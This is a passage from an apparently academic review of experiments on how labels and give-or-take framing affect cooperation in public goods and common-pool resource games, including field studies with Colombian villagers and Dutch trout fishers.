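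Researchers have also tested labels in dictator games, in which one player divides money and the other has no choice. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, found that the labels made no difference. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, likewise report that give or take frames had no effect in the dictator game.

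These results favour the explanation based on expectations, but the two explanations are hard to separate completely. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020), in *Playing a different game*, propose that a game's name changes how much players think their interests conflict. Someone who hears "stock exchange" may assume that one player's gain is the other's loss. That belief could make them expect less cooperation and feel less obliged to cooperate.

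### When "community" lowers contributions

A name can raise expectations only if people associate it with cooperation. In *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010) report a one-shot public goods game with 255 people in Bonn, who played in groups of three and had 20 tokens each. Some read instructions that used the phrase "the experiment", while others read "the community experiment" (*Gemeinschaftsexperiment*). After choosing, participants guessed what the others had contributed and what the others had guessed, and could earn 20 euros for each correct answer.

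With the community label, people contributed less, an average of 3.5 tokens instead of 5.2. They also expected less from each of the others, 5.3 tokens instead of 6.6. The evidence is weaker for contributions than for expectations, and some of the tests fall just short of statistical significance.

Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that *Gemeinschaft* ("community") has had unpleasant political associations in Germany since the Second World War. They also suggest that students in shared dormitories may have come to associate the word with nobody cleaning the kitchen. To test whether the word's associations mattered, they repeated the game with 48 students at St. Gallen, a small Swiss university with a strong community spirit. With the label, the Swiss students expected others to contribute more, and contributed more themselves, than the German students did. Without it, the two groups did not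 differ significantly. This supports the explanation, although the universities differ in many other ways and only about two dozen Swiss students can have seen each version.

Dufwenberg and colleagues also note that expectations can matter because some people dislike giving others less than those others expect. Such a person, asked to divide $1,000 with a stranger, might give half in the "let's-split-a-grand game" but only small change in the "German tipping game", even though the stranger has no decision to make in either. In the Bonn data, people who thought that others expected more from them did tend to contribute more. But the labels showed no effect in dictator games or among second movers, where players who feared disappointing others should also have responded to them. This counts against fear of disappointing others as the main reason why labels work.

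The link between guesses and contributions also does not show that people's expectations shaped their choices, because participants in Bonn guessed after they had chosen. People who had given nothing may have excused themselves by assuming that others would do the same.

The effect also reversed in a repeated game where players moved in sequence. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found higher contributions under the name "Wall Street" than under "Community". The difference disappeared after controlling for what players expected of one another and what they thought others expected of them. This again suggests that labels work through expectations, but players in a repeated game form their expectations partly by watching what others contribute, so expectations and contributions are bound to be correlated. It would help to find out what a label means to the people who will read it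 before using it to increase cooperation.

### One round or ten

Bernold and colleagues ran their own experiment with 188 people in Zurich. Participants played a linear public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each, under one of four names: "Community Game", "Wall Street Game", "Environment Game" or simply "Game". Everyone had to enter the session's name before playing, so they must at least have noticed it. They played once and then ten more rounds, with new group members each time.

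| Name | Single game | Round 1 of 10 | Average of 10 rounds | Expected from others over 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 11.2 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Environment | 11.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Game | 10.5 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Wall Street | 11.5 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

The figures are tokens contributed or expected. In the single game, the name made no significant difference, and people contributed slightly less under "Community" than under "Wall Street". With 48 people per name, the experiment can rule out an advantage for "Community" of more than about 12% of the tokens, but not the smaller advantages that most later experiments found. Over ten rounds, the advantage was 19% of the tokens, because contributions fell from 10.5 to 4.6 under "Wall Street" but fell much less under "Community".

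The effect of the name grew with experience, while the effect of Moir's announcement faded. One explanation is that a small early difference reinforces itself. If conditional cooperators start out slightly more hopeful, they contribute slightly more, and others see this and stay hopeful too.

But a chance difference can grow in the same way. The experimenters ran only two sessions of about 24 people for each name, and mixed the groups within a session after every round. A few free-riders could therefore have discouraged everybody else in their session. Bernold and colleagues' main test gives a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that so large a gap would arise by chance, but it treats all 96 people as independent when they came from four sessions. The result needs repeating with many more sessions.

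The experiment also measured how much weight people put on a stranger's earnings when dividing money. The name hardly changed these preferences, which is further evidence against the idea that labels make people more generous in general. But it did change how closely people's contributions matched their preferences. In the single game, the correlation between generosity and contributions was 0.64 under "Community" and 0.21 under "Wall Street". In the first of the ten rounds, the more generous half of the players contributed 76% of their tokens under "Community" and 49% under "Wall Street". The average for all players under "Wall Street" was 52%, so the less generous half must have contributed slightly more than the generous half in that round.

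Bernold and colleagues suggest that the word "community" encourages people who are already prosocial to act that way, rather than making people more prosocial. This would explain why averages can hide an effect, since generous people may give more under that name while selfish people give less. The suggestion is worth testing but not established, because there were only about two dozen generous players per name.

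Of the four names, "Environment Game" comes closest to describing a fishery or a pasture. Over ten rounds, contributions were slightly higher under this name than under plain "Game", but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What people bring to an unnamed game

Even an unnamed game can remind people of something familiar. In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eriksson and Strimling (2014) described a public goods game to 193 Americans without naming it and asked how much of 100 units they would contribute. Afterwards, 61% said that the game clearly reminded them of teamwork. They had offered 56 units on average, while the others had offered 45. Another 90 people saw the same game with a name. They offered 57 units in "The Teamwork Game" and 41 in "The Paying Taxes Game".

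These figures help to explain why prosocial labels raise offers only slightly compared with a neutral description. A label that made everyone think of teamwork would affect only the 39% who hadn't already done so. Raising their offers by 11 units each would lift the average, which was about 52 units without a label, by about 4 units. Eriksson and Strimling observed a rise of 5. A label that stopped people thinking of teamwork would affect the other 61%, and so would lower the average by more. If this explanation is right, a prosocial name should help most in a game that people would otherwise see as a business deal.

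The choices in these two studies were hypothetical. When Eriksson and Strimling gave participants a 10% chance of being paid according to the outcome, the gap between the two names shrank from 16 points to the 8.7 in the table above. Thinking of teamwork may make people contribute, or people who have just offered a large sum may describe the game as teamwork to match. To address this, Eriksson and Strimling asked some participants in the paid study about their associations before they chose how much to contribute, and still concluded that associations and labels have effects of similar size.

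Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, also found that people see the same game in very different ways, and that their view depends on which games they have just played. Participants given a neutral description therefore bring a mixture of their own frames to the game.

### Labels and common-pool games

None of the 11 experiments that Bernold and colleagues collected used a common-pool game. No other published experiment appears to have given the same common-pool game a self-serving name in one condition and a prosocial name in another. All the evidence on labels comes from games in which a selfish player's best choice does not depend on what others do.

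The nearest case is a 1991 experiment by Martichuski and Bell, in which people drew on a shared resource. Some of them read a "Golden Rule" message, which said they could earn many points by choosing exactly as they would want other people to choose. The experimenters praised some players for restraint, criticised some for taking too much, and gave others no feedback. Praise and criticism worked only for players who had read the message.

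The message gives players much more information than a name does. In the four-player example, a player who asks what everyone should take arrives at 25 units each, the social optimum, while the name "Community Game" doesn't point to any number. The message also presents restraint as a way to earn more, which is true only if the other players hold back too. It could therefore have worked as a moral appeal, as advice about the payoffs, or as a sign that others would hold back. In any of these cases, a positive result would be weak evidence that labels affect behavior.

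It matters more in a commons than in a public goods game whether a label changes what players want or what they expect others to do. Suppose a name leads each of the four players to expect each of the others to take 36 units instead of 40. A player who matches the others takes 4 units less, but a selfish player now does best by taking (200 − 108)/2 = 46 units, 6 more than before. Total extraction falls only if more than 60% of players are matchers. In a linear public goods game, a name that makes players expect more cooperation can't backfire this way, because selfish players contribute nothing whatever they expect.

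Real groups may be close to that threshold. Bernold and colleagues classified between 60% and 77% of their participants as conditional cooperators, depending on the name of the game. However, people who match others' contributions to a pot may not match others' restraint in a fishery. If labels work mainly through expectations, a prosocial name might reduce extraction in the investment game only slightly, or might increase it. It would be more likely to reduce extraction in the request game with a pool of known size, where players only need to agree on a division.

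## Experiments that describe the same choice as giving or taking

Researchers have directly tested externality frames, but not labels, in a common-pool game. The idea came from a public goods experiment meant to explain why people cooperate in some laboratory games and hardly at all in others.

### Doing good and doing harm

In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1994, published in a journal in 1995), Andreoni asked why people cooperate more in some experiments than in others. In public goods games, people put a substantial share of their tokens into the pot, but in the common-pool games of Walker, Gardner and Ostrom, players took at least as much as the Nash level. Market experiments gave equally selfish results. In a 1983 experiment by Plott, every trade harmed all the traders, but they ignored the harm and reached the Nash equilibrium within two or three periods. Andreoni noticed that people's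 choices benefited others in the public goods games but harmed others in the other experiments, and suggested that this difference alone might explain part of the gap in cooperation.

To test the idea, Andreoni described one linear public goods game in two ways. Players in groups of five had 60 tokens each. Each token a player kept earned that player one cent, and each token put in the pot earned half a cent for each of the five. In the positive frame, the instructions said that contributions raise everybody's earnings. In the negative frame, they said that every token a player keeps costs each of the others half a cent, and everyone received a fixed 120 cents per round to make up the difference. The payoffs are identical. If the other four players keep K of their 240 tokens, they contribute 240 − K, which earns the fifth player 120 − K/2 cents in the positive frame. In the negative frame,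 the fifth player receives the fixed 120 cents and loses K/2.

Eighty economics students played ten rounds, 40 in each frame, with new groups every round.

| | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed, positive frame | 48% | 21% | 34% |
| Tokens contributed, negative frame | 28% | 1% | 16% |
| Players contributing nothing, positive frame | 30% | 43% | 35% |
| Players contributing nothing, negative frame | 48% | 90% | 64% |

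Andreoni remarks that if economists had known only the negative frame, cooperation in public goods games might not have puzzled them much. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, since all but one of the students could say afterwards which choices would earn them the most. The size of the effect is less certain, because each frame had only two sessions and the first-round gap was 35 percentage points in one pair and 4 in the other. But contributions over all ten rounds were higher in both positive sessions than in either negative one, and later experiments with linear games found an effect in the same direction.

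People who care only about how much others earn should behave the same way in both frames, because the earnings are the same. Andreoni concluded that people must enjoy doing good (the "warm glow") more than they dislike doing harm (the "cold prickle"). If so, describing restraint in a fishery as doing good should reduce overextraction.

### The same test in a commons

Isaksen and colleagues tested that prediction with 312 students in Oslo, who played in 78 groups of four. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and the experimenters paid each student for one round drawn at random. Each student divided 60 tokens between accounts A and B, and tokens in A were better for the other players than tokens in B. Each group played one of three games in one of the two frames.

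The first game was linear, with the payoffs used earlier to introduce public goods games. The second was a non-linear public goods game, in which each extra token adds less to the proceeds of the pot. At the Nash equilibrium each player contributes 20 tokens, and at the optimum each contributes 50. The third was the common-pool game from the worked example, where account B is the resource and account A is the outside alternative. Each token in B earned the same amount in both frames. This amount was described as "the sum of tokens allocated to account A by all members" in the positive frame and as "240 minus the sum of tokens allocated to account B" in the negative frame.

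On the degree-of-cooperation scale, where 0% is the Nash level and 100% the optimum, the results were:

| Game | Groups | Positive frame | Negative frame | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods | 27 | 46% | 26% | 20.5 | 6.7 |
| Non-linear public goods | 12 | 21% | 18% | 3.1 | 13.7 |
| Common-pool | 39 | −3% | −13% | 10.2 | 6.6 |

In the common-pool game, these scores correspond to about 40.5 units each in the positive frame and 42 in the negative one. The Nash level is 40 and the optimum is 25. The average was therefore about 1.5 units lower in the positive frame, which stressed the good done by restraint, while reaching the optimum from the negative frame would have required a cut of about 17 units each.

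Even that reduction may be due to chance. Isaksen and colleagues ran two tests and got conflicting results. The first ranks the groups by their average cooperation and gives a probability of 0.049 that so large a difference would arise by chance. The second is a regression on individual choices that allows for group members influencing one another, and it gives 0.123. Isaksen and colleagues rely on the second result because it accounts for this influence, but the first test does too, since it treats each group as a single observation. Neither result is strong evidence that the frame worked or that it didn't.

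The timing also differed between the games. In the linear game, the gap was 18 points in the first round and 16 in the last. In the common-pool game, the two frames were about level for the first three rounds and differed by about 13 points on average afterwards. Isaksen and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the frame did not coordinate expectations, because if it had, it should have mattered from the start. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but players had already seen the results of a practice round before the first round, and in the Zurich experiment with "Community" and "Wall Street" the gap also emerged only with repetition.

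The experiment also roughly answers Andreoni's question about the two bodies of research. Experimenters usually describe public goods games positively and common-pool games negatively, and here those two versions were 59 points apart. Describing the common-pool game positively narrows that gap by 10 points, while describing the public goods game negatively narrows it by 20 or 21. Wording would therefore account for between a sixth and a third of the gap, and the rest must come from the games themselves.

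### Why a commons might cancel the frame

Isaksen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to strategic substitutes, the same feature that might make a prosocial name backfire. Suppose a positive description leads players in the worked example to expect the others to take 35 units each instead of 40. Players who match the others take 5 units less, but a selfish player's best choice rises from 40 to 47.5. Many people want both to match the others and to earn the most. A player who chose the midpoint would take 41.25, slightly more than before. In the linear public goods game, a selfish player's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so nothing offsets the wish to match them.

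The non-linear public goods game has stronger strategic substitutes. A selfish player wants the group's total to reach 80 tokens and will contribute whatever is missing. If the player expects the others to give 25 each instead of 20, the best contribution falls from 20 to 5. This game has no rivalry, and Isaksen and colleagues found no framing effect in it, so they concluded that strategic substitutes are enough to remove the effect.

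Two other results fit this account. First, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer did find a framing effect in a non-linear public goods game in 1999. The diminishing returns in their game applied to the tokens a player kept, so contributions by others did not weaken anyone's own reason to give. Second, the Oslo students gave more in the linear game after the rest of their group had given more, but in the common-pool game they took more after the others had held back. The reaction in the common-pool game came only after a delay of two rounds, which is hard to explain.

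Strategic substitutes are a much poorer explanation for the low level of cooperation in the commons. When all four players take x units, a player who cuts back by one unit loses 200 − 5x points and gives the other three 3x points between them. At 42 units, a player who took one unit less would have earned 10 points more. Anyone who contributes in the linear game gives up 20 points to provide the others with 60. People willing to make the same trade in the common-pool game would cut back to about 33 units each. That would give them a score of 44%, close to what the positively framed linear groups achieved, but the common-pool groups scored below zero.

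Isaksen and colleagues also find it odd that cooperation was lowest where it reduced a player's own earnings the least. They suggest that players may hold back less when they are unsure how much restraint will achieve or who will benefit from it. The wording may also have contributed. In the linear game, the positive frame mentions a fixed gift of 20 points for every token. In the common-pool game, it describes a rate of return, and players have to work out for themselves that leaving units alone raises the earnings of others. This is harder to understand, which may partly explain why the frame had little effect there.

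### How firm is the difference between the games?

Finding a significant effect in one game and no significant effect in another does not establish that the effects differ. Isaksen and colleagues did not report a test of the difference, but their standard errors allow one. Each student played only one game, so the errors are independent. Dividing the difference between the linear and common-pool effects by its own standard error gives

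(20.5 − 10.2)/√(6.7² + 6.6²) = 10.3/9.4 ≈ 1.1

A difference usually counts as significant when this ratio is about 2 or more. The ratio is also 1.1 between the linear and non-linear games, and 0.5 between the non-linear and common-pool games, so by this standard none of the three framing effects differs significantly from the others.

The argument about strategic substitutes depends on the non-linear game, which is the weakest part of the evidence. Only 12 groups played it, and its margin of error runs from −24 to +30 points, which includes the full effect found in the linear game. Because one session crashed, the positive frame had only four groups, all from the same session. Fifteen of those 16 students were women, and most studied natural sciences, unlike the students in the negative frame.

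The result also depends on the scale. Measured in tokens, the frame moved choices by 12.3 in the linear game and 1.5 in the common-pool game, and the same calculation gives a significant ratio of 2.6. But the distance from the Nash level to the optimum is 60 tokens in the linear game and only 15 in the common-pool game, so equal progress towards the optimum would be four times smaller in tokens in the common-pool game. The payout results are consistent with those on the cooperation scale. The positive frame raised average earnings by 19 kroner in the linear game and 7 in the common-pool game, about 16% of the difference between the Nash level and the optimum in both games. Payouts are noisy because each depended on a single random round, but they don't suggest that the frame worked only in the linear game.

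If the true difference between the linear and common-pool effects is 10 points, an experiment would need about 430 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Oslo experiment had 66 groups in those two games.

The practical conclusion in the title *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons* is better supported than the article's explanation. The margin of error for the common-pool game allows an effect of up to 23 points, or 3.5 units per person. An effect that large would reduce extraction from 42 units each to 38.5, still far above the optimum of 25. By comparison, a single conversation raised the score by roughly 28 points in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's 25-token groups, and talking before every round raised it by 47.

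### Starting with the tokens or with the pool

In the experiments by Andreoni and by Isaksen and colleagues, the instructions described the consequences differently across conditions, but players always divided tokens between two accounts. Give or take frames instead change where the tokens start.

Most experiments since 1986 that found a difference between the frames found less cooperation in the take frame, although psychology offers a reason to expect more. People tend to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. Giving away tokens feels like a loss, while leaving them in a pool only means forgoing a gain, so restraint should be easier than generosity. People also tend to stick with the current state, which favours leaving a full pool alone. Brewer and Kramer's 1986 experiment, mentioned earlier for its results on group size, fits this prediction, as people left more in the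 common resource than they gave to the equivalent public good.

Cox and Stoddard (2015), in *Framing and Feedback in Social Dilemmas with Partners and Strangers*, looked for the conditions that decide the direction. In their experiment, 252 students in South Dakota played 15 rounds in groups of three. In the give frame, each had 80 tokens, and every token given added 2.25 to a group account that the three shared equally. In the take frame, the account started with 540, and each player could take up to 80 tokens, each of which reduced it by 2.25. If T is the total the group takes, a player who takes t ends up with

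t + (540 − 2.25T)/3 = t + 180 − 0.75T

Taking 80 − g in this game pays the same as giving g in the other. The instructions didn't use the words "give" and "take", to avoid hinting at the right answer.

Cox and Stoddard also varied whether players stayed with the same partners and whether they saw each person's choice or only the group's total. In the first round, people cooperated more when taking than when giving. Over all 15 rounds, average cooperation did not differ clearly between giving and taking. The exception was among groups that kept the same members, where those that took and saw individual choices cooperated more than those that gave and saw only totals.

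The frame had a clearer effect on how often people chose either extreme, which an average can conceal. In fixed groups whose members saw only totals, the odds that a player kept everything were more than nine times as high in the take frame. But complete cooperation was also most common in the take frame, among players who could see one another's choices.

More extreme behaviour also makes averages less reliable. If 30 people each give half their tokens, the average is 50%. If each gives everything or nothing with equal probability, the expected average is still 50%, but the average in a typical experiment will be off by about 9 points. The error is larger in fixed groups, whose members copy one another. Two small experiments could easily find opposite effects even when the true averages are the same.

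The evidence for this pattern has limits. The researchers ran an extra session only for the condition where behaviour already looked most extreme. That session showed the same pattern, but the condition had far more men than women, and men in fixed groups were more likely than women to go to either extreme. The conditions with changing partners had only two independent sessions each.

### What people return

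In 2017, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia tested whether people respond differently to the same behaviour by others when they are maintaining an existing public good rather than providing a new one. The incentives were identical in both tasks. Most participants were conditional cooperators, and the others included free-riders, who gave nothing whatever the rest did. When the task was to maintain the good, fewer people cooperated conditionally and more were free-riders, so average cooperation was lower.

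One plausible reason is that people easily recognise a contribution as kind and want to return it, while a player who leaves the pool alone has not visibly done anything. Taking, however, is a visible offence. This would also explain why the team found the opposite pattern for punishment, with people punishing more when maintaining a good than when providing one. That result is not conclusive, because Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter found in 2011 that people punished about equally in give and take frames for a given pattern of contributions.

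Gächter, Kölle and Quercia also simulated 1,000 experiments, using people's attitudes to cooperation in each frame and their beliefs about others. Cooperation was lower on average in the taking frame, but about 30% of the simulated experiments showed no effect or the opposite effect. Published experiments can therefore disagree even if the taking frame does tend to reduce cooperation.

Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) put time limits on decisions in both kinds of problem in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*. They describe selfish impulses as especially threatening when people have to maintain something, and recommend encouraging people to deliberate about problems such as energy use and the overuse of antibiotics. Their experiments used one-shot public goods games, so their advice about maintaining real resources still needs testing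 in the field, as they acknowledge.

If conditional cooperation is weaker when people take rather than give, a commons has a disadvantage beyond its payoffs. Expecting others to hold back would have less effect on people who match others, while selfish players would have just as much reason to exploit others' restraint. However, no participant in these experiments faced both a decision to take and the payoffs of a commons.

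### When there is a rule to break

Real users of a shared resource often have a quota, so the relevant question may be who obeys it. In 2023, Wyszynski and Bauer published an online experiment with 202 participants, half in each frame, who belonged to communities of about 100. In the give frame, each person started with between 1,200 and 2,000 points and the common account was empty. In the take frame, each person started with between 0 and 800 points and the account held 120,000. The rule in both frames was that participants should finish with no more than 1,000 points of their own. The experimenters then divided the common account equally among all who had at least 1,000. Participants had to select "I agree" to the rule before they could continue.

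About 33% of participants broke the rule when giving and 50% when taking, a difference of 17 percentage points with a margin of error from about 3 to 30. Those who cheated did so by similar amounts, averaging 386 points when giving and 426 when taking. But 21% gave more than the rule required and 26% took less than it allowed, even though they lost their share of the common account by doing so. As a result, the average participant kept only 37 points more than the rule allowed when giving and 77 more when taking, on required amounts of around 600. The frame had a larger effect on how many people cheated than on how much was left in the common account.

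In the take frame, people who started with more points broke the rule more often, from 21% of those who started with nothing to 80% of those who started with 800. Wyszynski and Bauer describe this as more cheating by people who needed less, but these people also had more to gain. No one could take more than 1,200 points, so a person who started with nothing could exceed the limit by at most 200, while someone who started with 800 could exceed it by 1,000. In the give frame, where the possible gains from cheating covered the same range, the number of points people started with made no clear difference.

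The two versions have the same payoffs if each person in the take frame is matched with someone who has 1,200 points more in the give frame. But everyone in the give frame already had the 1,000 points required for a share, while everyone in the take frame had to take something to qualify, so some of the extra cheating may have come from starting out short of points. A correction screen also enforced the 1,200-point limit after someone entered a larger amount, so people in the take frame may not have known how much they could gain.

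### Why the results conflict

Cox and Stoddard list 17 earlier experiments on linear public goods games. Eight found more cooperation in the give frame, two found more in the take frame and seven found no effect. Sorting the list by how the experimenters formed groups produces a pattern:

| Groups | More when giving | No effect | More when taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | 5 | 1 | 0 |
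| Same partners throughout | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Only one round | 2 | 2 | 1 |

People with fixed partners soon see how their own group behaves, which may influence them more than the wording does. But fixed groups also come to differ from one another by chance, which makes a real effect of the wording harder to detect. Cox and Stoddard's own experiment doesn't fit the pattern well, because the take frame did at least as well as the give frame whether partners were fixed or changing.

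The list also combines two kinds of wording. It includes Andreoni's experiment and two that followed its design under give or take frames, though their participants never took anything from a pool. Researchers also classify individual experiments differently. Cox and Stoddard list the 2011 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues as showing no effect, while Wyszynski and Bauer count it among those that favour giving.

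The emphasis of the instructions may also matter. In a 1997 study, De Dreu and McCusker found that people cooperated more when taking than when giving if the instructions focused on individual gain, and more when giving if they focused on the benefit to the group. Expectations may matter too. The Bonn experiment described earlier, in which the word "community" lowered contributions, also varied whether people gave or took. People cooperated more when they gave, and the frames changed both what they did and what they expected of others.

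Many comparisons between giving and taking outside the laboratory don't hold payoffs equal. Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022) point out that providing and maintaining public goods differ in many ways in real life. Standard public goods games and standard common-pool games also differ in many ways, so a difference in cooperation between them cannot measure the effect of wording. Andreoni, Isaksen and colleagues, and Cox and Stoddard all compared versions of a game with identical payoffs.

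The take version of a public goods game differs from a fishery, even when its payoffs match those of the give version. In Cox and Stoddard's take frame, a player who takes a token gains 1 and loses 0.75 through the shared account, a net gain of 0.25 however much the others take. In a fishery, taking is more profitable when others hold back. What remains in Cox and Stoddard's shared account is also divided equally. Of the experiments described here, only the one in Oslo changed the wording of a game with both strategic substitutes and rivalry, and it did not change where the tokens started. A direct test would start all 240 tokens of the worked example inside the resource for some groups and outside it for others, and let the players move them.

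## Experiments with fishers, farmers and other resource users

Most of the players described so far were students who moved tokens between accounts. People who live off a forest or a fishery have dealt with shared resources before, often know the other users, and have to work to take more. In *Using games for social learning to promote self-governance*, Janssen, Falk and colleagues describe a comparison in which students and real resource users made similar choices, except that the students never left any of the resource unused, while the real users left some to recover. Foresters, fishers and irrigators also behaved much the same whether a game was about their own resource or one they knew less well.

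### A weak rule and a few minutes of talk

In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) ran a game in three rural areas of Colombia where people depend on local forests for wood. In each round, players chose how many months of the year, from 0 to 8, to spend collecting firewood, and earned a wage for the remaining months. The more wood a group collected, the worse the water became for all its members. The 112 villagers played in 14 groups of eight, and most had known one another for years.

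The social optimum was 1 month each in the forest. The Nash level was 6 months, at which players earned about 24% of what they could have earned at the optimum. If seven players spend 2 months each in the forest, the eighth does best by spending 8 months there. If the eighth spends 3 months instead, that player earns 124 fewer points and each of the others earns 71 more. The game has strategic substitutes, like the investment game, but no rivalry, because dirty water reduces every player's earnings by the same amount however much wood they collect.

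All groups first played at least eight rounds without talking. Nine of them could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still couldn't talk, but the experimenters announced a rule that nobody should spend more than 1 month in the forest. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in each round, and inspected players lost 100 points for every month over the limit. The average penalty was therefore 6.25 points per extra month, which was too little to make selfish players comply but enough to lower the Nash level from 6 months to 5. Cardenas and colleagues kept enforcement weak because that is what villagers usually face.

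| | Months, last 3 rounds before the change | Months, first 3 rounds after | Months, last 3 rounds after | Earnings per round, last 3 before | Earnings per round, last 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (5 groups) | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 | 403 | 366 |
| Talk (9 groups) | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 | 369 | 470 |

Before the change, the villagers' degree of cooperation was about 0.3, while students in the 8-player investment game mostly scored around zero or below. But the villagers' game had different payoffs and mentioned wood and water, so the gap may not be due to the villagers themselves.

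In the first round under the rule, the villagers spent less than 2 months in the forest on average. The fine can't explain such a large drop. They may have felt obliged to obey, or they may have taken the limit as advice, since it was also the best amount for the group. They then learned that breaking the rule cost little and that others were breaking it too, and by the end they were taking as much as before.

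Cardenas and colleagues argue that the rule also made people more selfish, an effect known as crowding out. They measured how far each player's choice was from the one that would have earned that player the most, given what the others did. This distance fell from 3.5 months just before the rule to 1.7 at the end. Part of the fall may come from the measure itself. If the other seven players take a total of 29 months, a selfish player does best with 8 months without the fine and 7 with it. Someone who ignored the fine and took 4 months both times would appear one month more selfish, even though choosing 7 months over 8 earns only 2 more points.

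The five groups also reacted very differently to the rule. One complied almost fully and was earning 641 points per player per round by the end. The other four earned 373 before the rule and 296 at the end, when their choices were close to the selfish optimum. Four groups provide little evidence that weak rules do harm in general. Over the first nine rounds after the change, the groups with the rule earned 449 points per round, close to the 471 earned by the groups that talked. The evidence is stronger that the gain from talking lasted and the gain from the rule did not.

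No group had both the rule and the chance to talk. Janssen and colleagues review experiments by DeCaro and colleagues in which enforcement improved voluntary cooperation only when people could vote. Cardenas and colleagues also suspected that the way officials present a rule matters, and proposed testing the same rule under different descriptions.

The review by Janssen and colleagues includes a related test of wording by Czap and colleagues. Players made more environmentally friendly choices when a message appealed to empathy, stressing water quality and the people downstream, than when it appealed to self-interest. This is encouraging for prosocial wording, but people downstream can't exploit the players' restraint as other users of a commons can.

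### Real trout

*From the lab to the field* (Stoop, Noussair and van Soest, 2011) used real fish, whereas the villagers' forest was imaginary. The participants were customers of a commercial trout pond in the Netherlands, typically men over fifty. They fished for six periods of 40 minutes in groups of four, without knowing who else was in their group. Each fisher could catch and keep up to two trout per period. For every trout a fisher left uncaught, each of the other three members received €2, and the fisher who held back received nothing for it. If nobody in the group caught anything all morning, each would go home with €72.

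Holding back was better for the group only if catching a trout was worth less than €6 to the fisher. At ponds in the region that charged by the fish, the price was between €1.95 and €3. In a survey of the pond's customers, 18 of the 20 who named a price valued their first fish at less than €6.

A small catch doesn't show restraint, because trout don't always bite. Stoop and colleagues therefore ran other sessions without the payments and compared the catch and how often people cast their lines. Fishers cast 0.63 times a minute with the payments and 0.59 times without them, and they caught at least as many fish with the payments as without. They showed no sign of cooperation in any period, including the first. In the June sessions, when the water was too warm for good fishing, fishers earned an average of €62.71 out of the possible €72, so earnings alone would have suggested almost full cooperation.

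Only 11 groups fished with the payments and 8 without, so the comparison could have missed a small amount of cooperation. But players in laboratory public goods games usually start by contributing a substantial share of their tokens, and at the pond both measures differed slightly in the opposite direction from what cooperation would produce.

To find the reason, Stoop and colleagues designed a pen-and-paper version of the game and changed the players and the place one at a time. Players decided whether to catch zero, one or two imaginary fish per period. Each fish caught earned the player €1, and each fish left alone earned each of the other three players €0.50. A player would earn €12 in total if everyone caught the maximum and €18 if nobody caught anything, so average earnings show how many fish the players left alone.

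| Players | Place | What they gave up | Share of fish left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Laboratory | Money | 16% |
| Fishers | Restaurant at the pond | Money | 28% |
| Fishers | Beside the pond, while fishing | Money | 38% |
| Fishers | In the pond | Real fish | No sign of restraint |

Fishers were therefore more cooperative than students, and more cooperative outdoors than indoors. Fishing vocabulary doesn't explain the result either, since all the pen-and-paper versions used words like "fish", "catch" and "pond".

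Two explanations remained. People may be unwilling to fish less, or they may find it hard to weigh their own fish against other people's money. To test which was right, Stoop and colleagues ran another experiment at the pond in which catching fewer fish early let a group catch more later. Each group had a shared quota of eight trout for the first hour, and any unused quota could grow before the next hour. A group that caught four fish in each of the first three hours could catch eight in the last, for a total of 20. A group that caught all eight in the first hour had to leave. Players also earned €5 for each fish they caught.

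Only two of the eight groups used up their quota before the last hour, and the other six still had some left at the end. Those six had failed to catch the remaining fish rather than chosen to leave them, since fishers cast about as often when little of the quota was left as when there was plenty. Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2015) published this experiment separately in *Cooperation in a Dynamic Fishing Game* and describe it as strong support for the Nash prediction.

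Stoop and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on what people have to give up. One objection is that the participants had come to the pond to fish. The researchers reply that students come to the laboratory to earn money and still give some of it away, and that in the quota experiment restraint would have brought more fishing. Still, people who fish for fun immediately lose some of their enjoyment when they cast less, whereas commercial fishers who hold back give up some catch but save work and fuel. Stoop and colleagues leave open whether commercial fishers would behave the same way.

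How clearly players could see each other's choices may also matter. In the paper game, they could see exactly how many fish everyone had chosen to catch. At the pond, a small catch could mean restraint or bad luck, so fishers couldn't easily show that they were cooperating or tell whether others were. This would discourage conditional cooperators even if they didn't mind fishing less.

In *Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment* (2011), the same researchers let players punish and reward one another. Players mostly punished those who didn't cooperate, but de Melo and Piaggio (2012) report that cooperation did not change significantly.

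### Neighbours or the whole country

The French experiment mentioned earlier, by Tisserand and colleagues, gave up realism for a larger sample. On one evening in September 2015, 2,813 visitors to a science event in eleven cities took part. *Mise en place d'une expérience avec le grand public* (Loheac, Alia and colleagues, 2017) describes the design. Each person decided, once only, how many units, from 0 to 5, to take from a local resource shared by 10 people in their city, and how many to take from a national resource shared by 100 people across France. Both resources started with 23 units per user.

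Some participants played fishers with access to a lake and the sea, where the stock grew by 15% between one generation of players and the next. The others played woodcutters with access to a wood and a forest, where the stock grew by 5%. Participants didn't know which generation they were in. In some sessions, the experimenters told them that each fisher could take three fish, or each woodcutter one tree, without shrinking the stock. For example, if ten people take three fish each from a lake of 230 fish, the remaining 200 grow back to 230.

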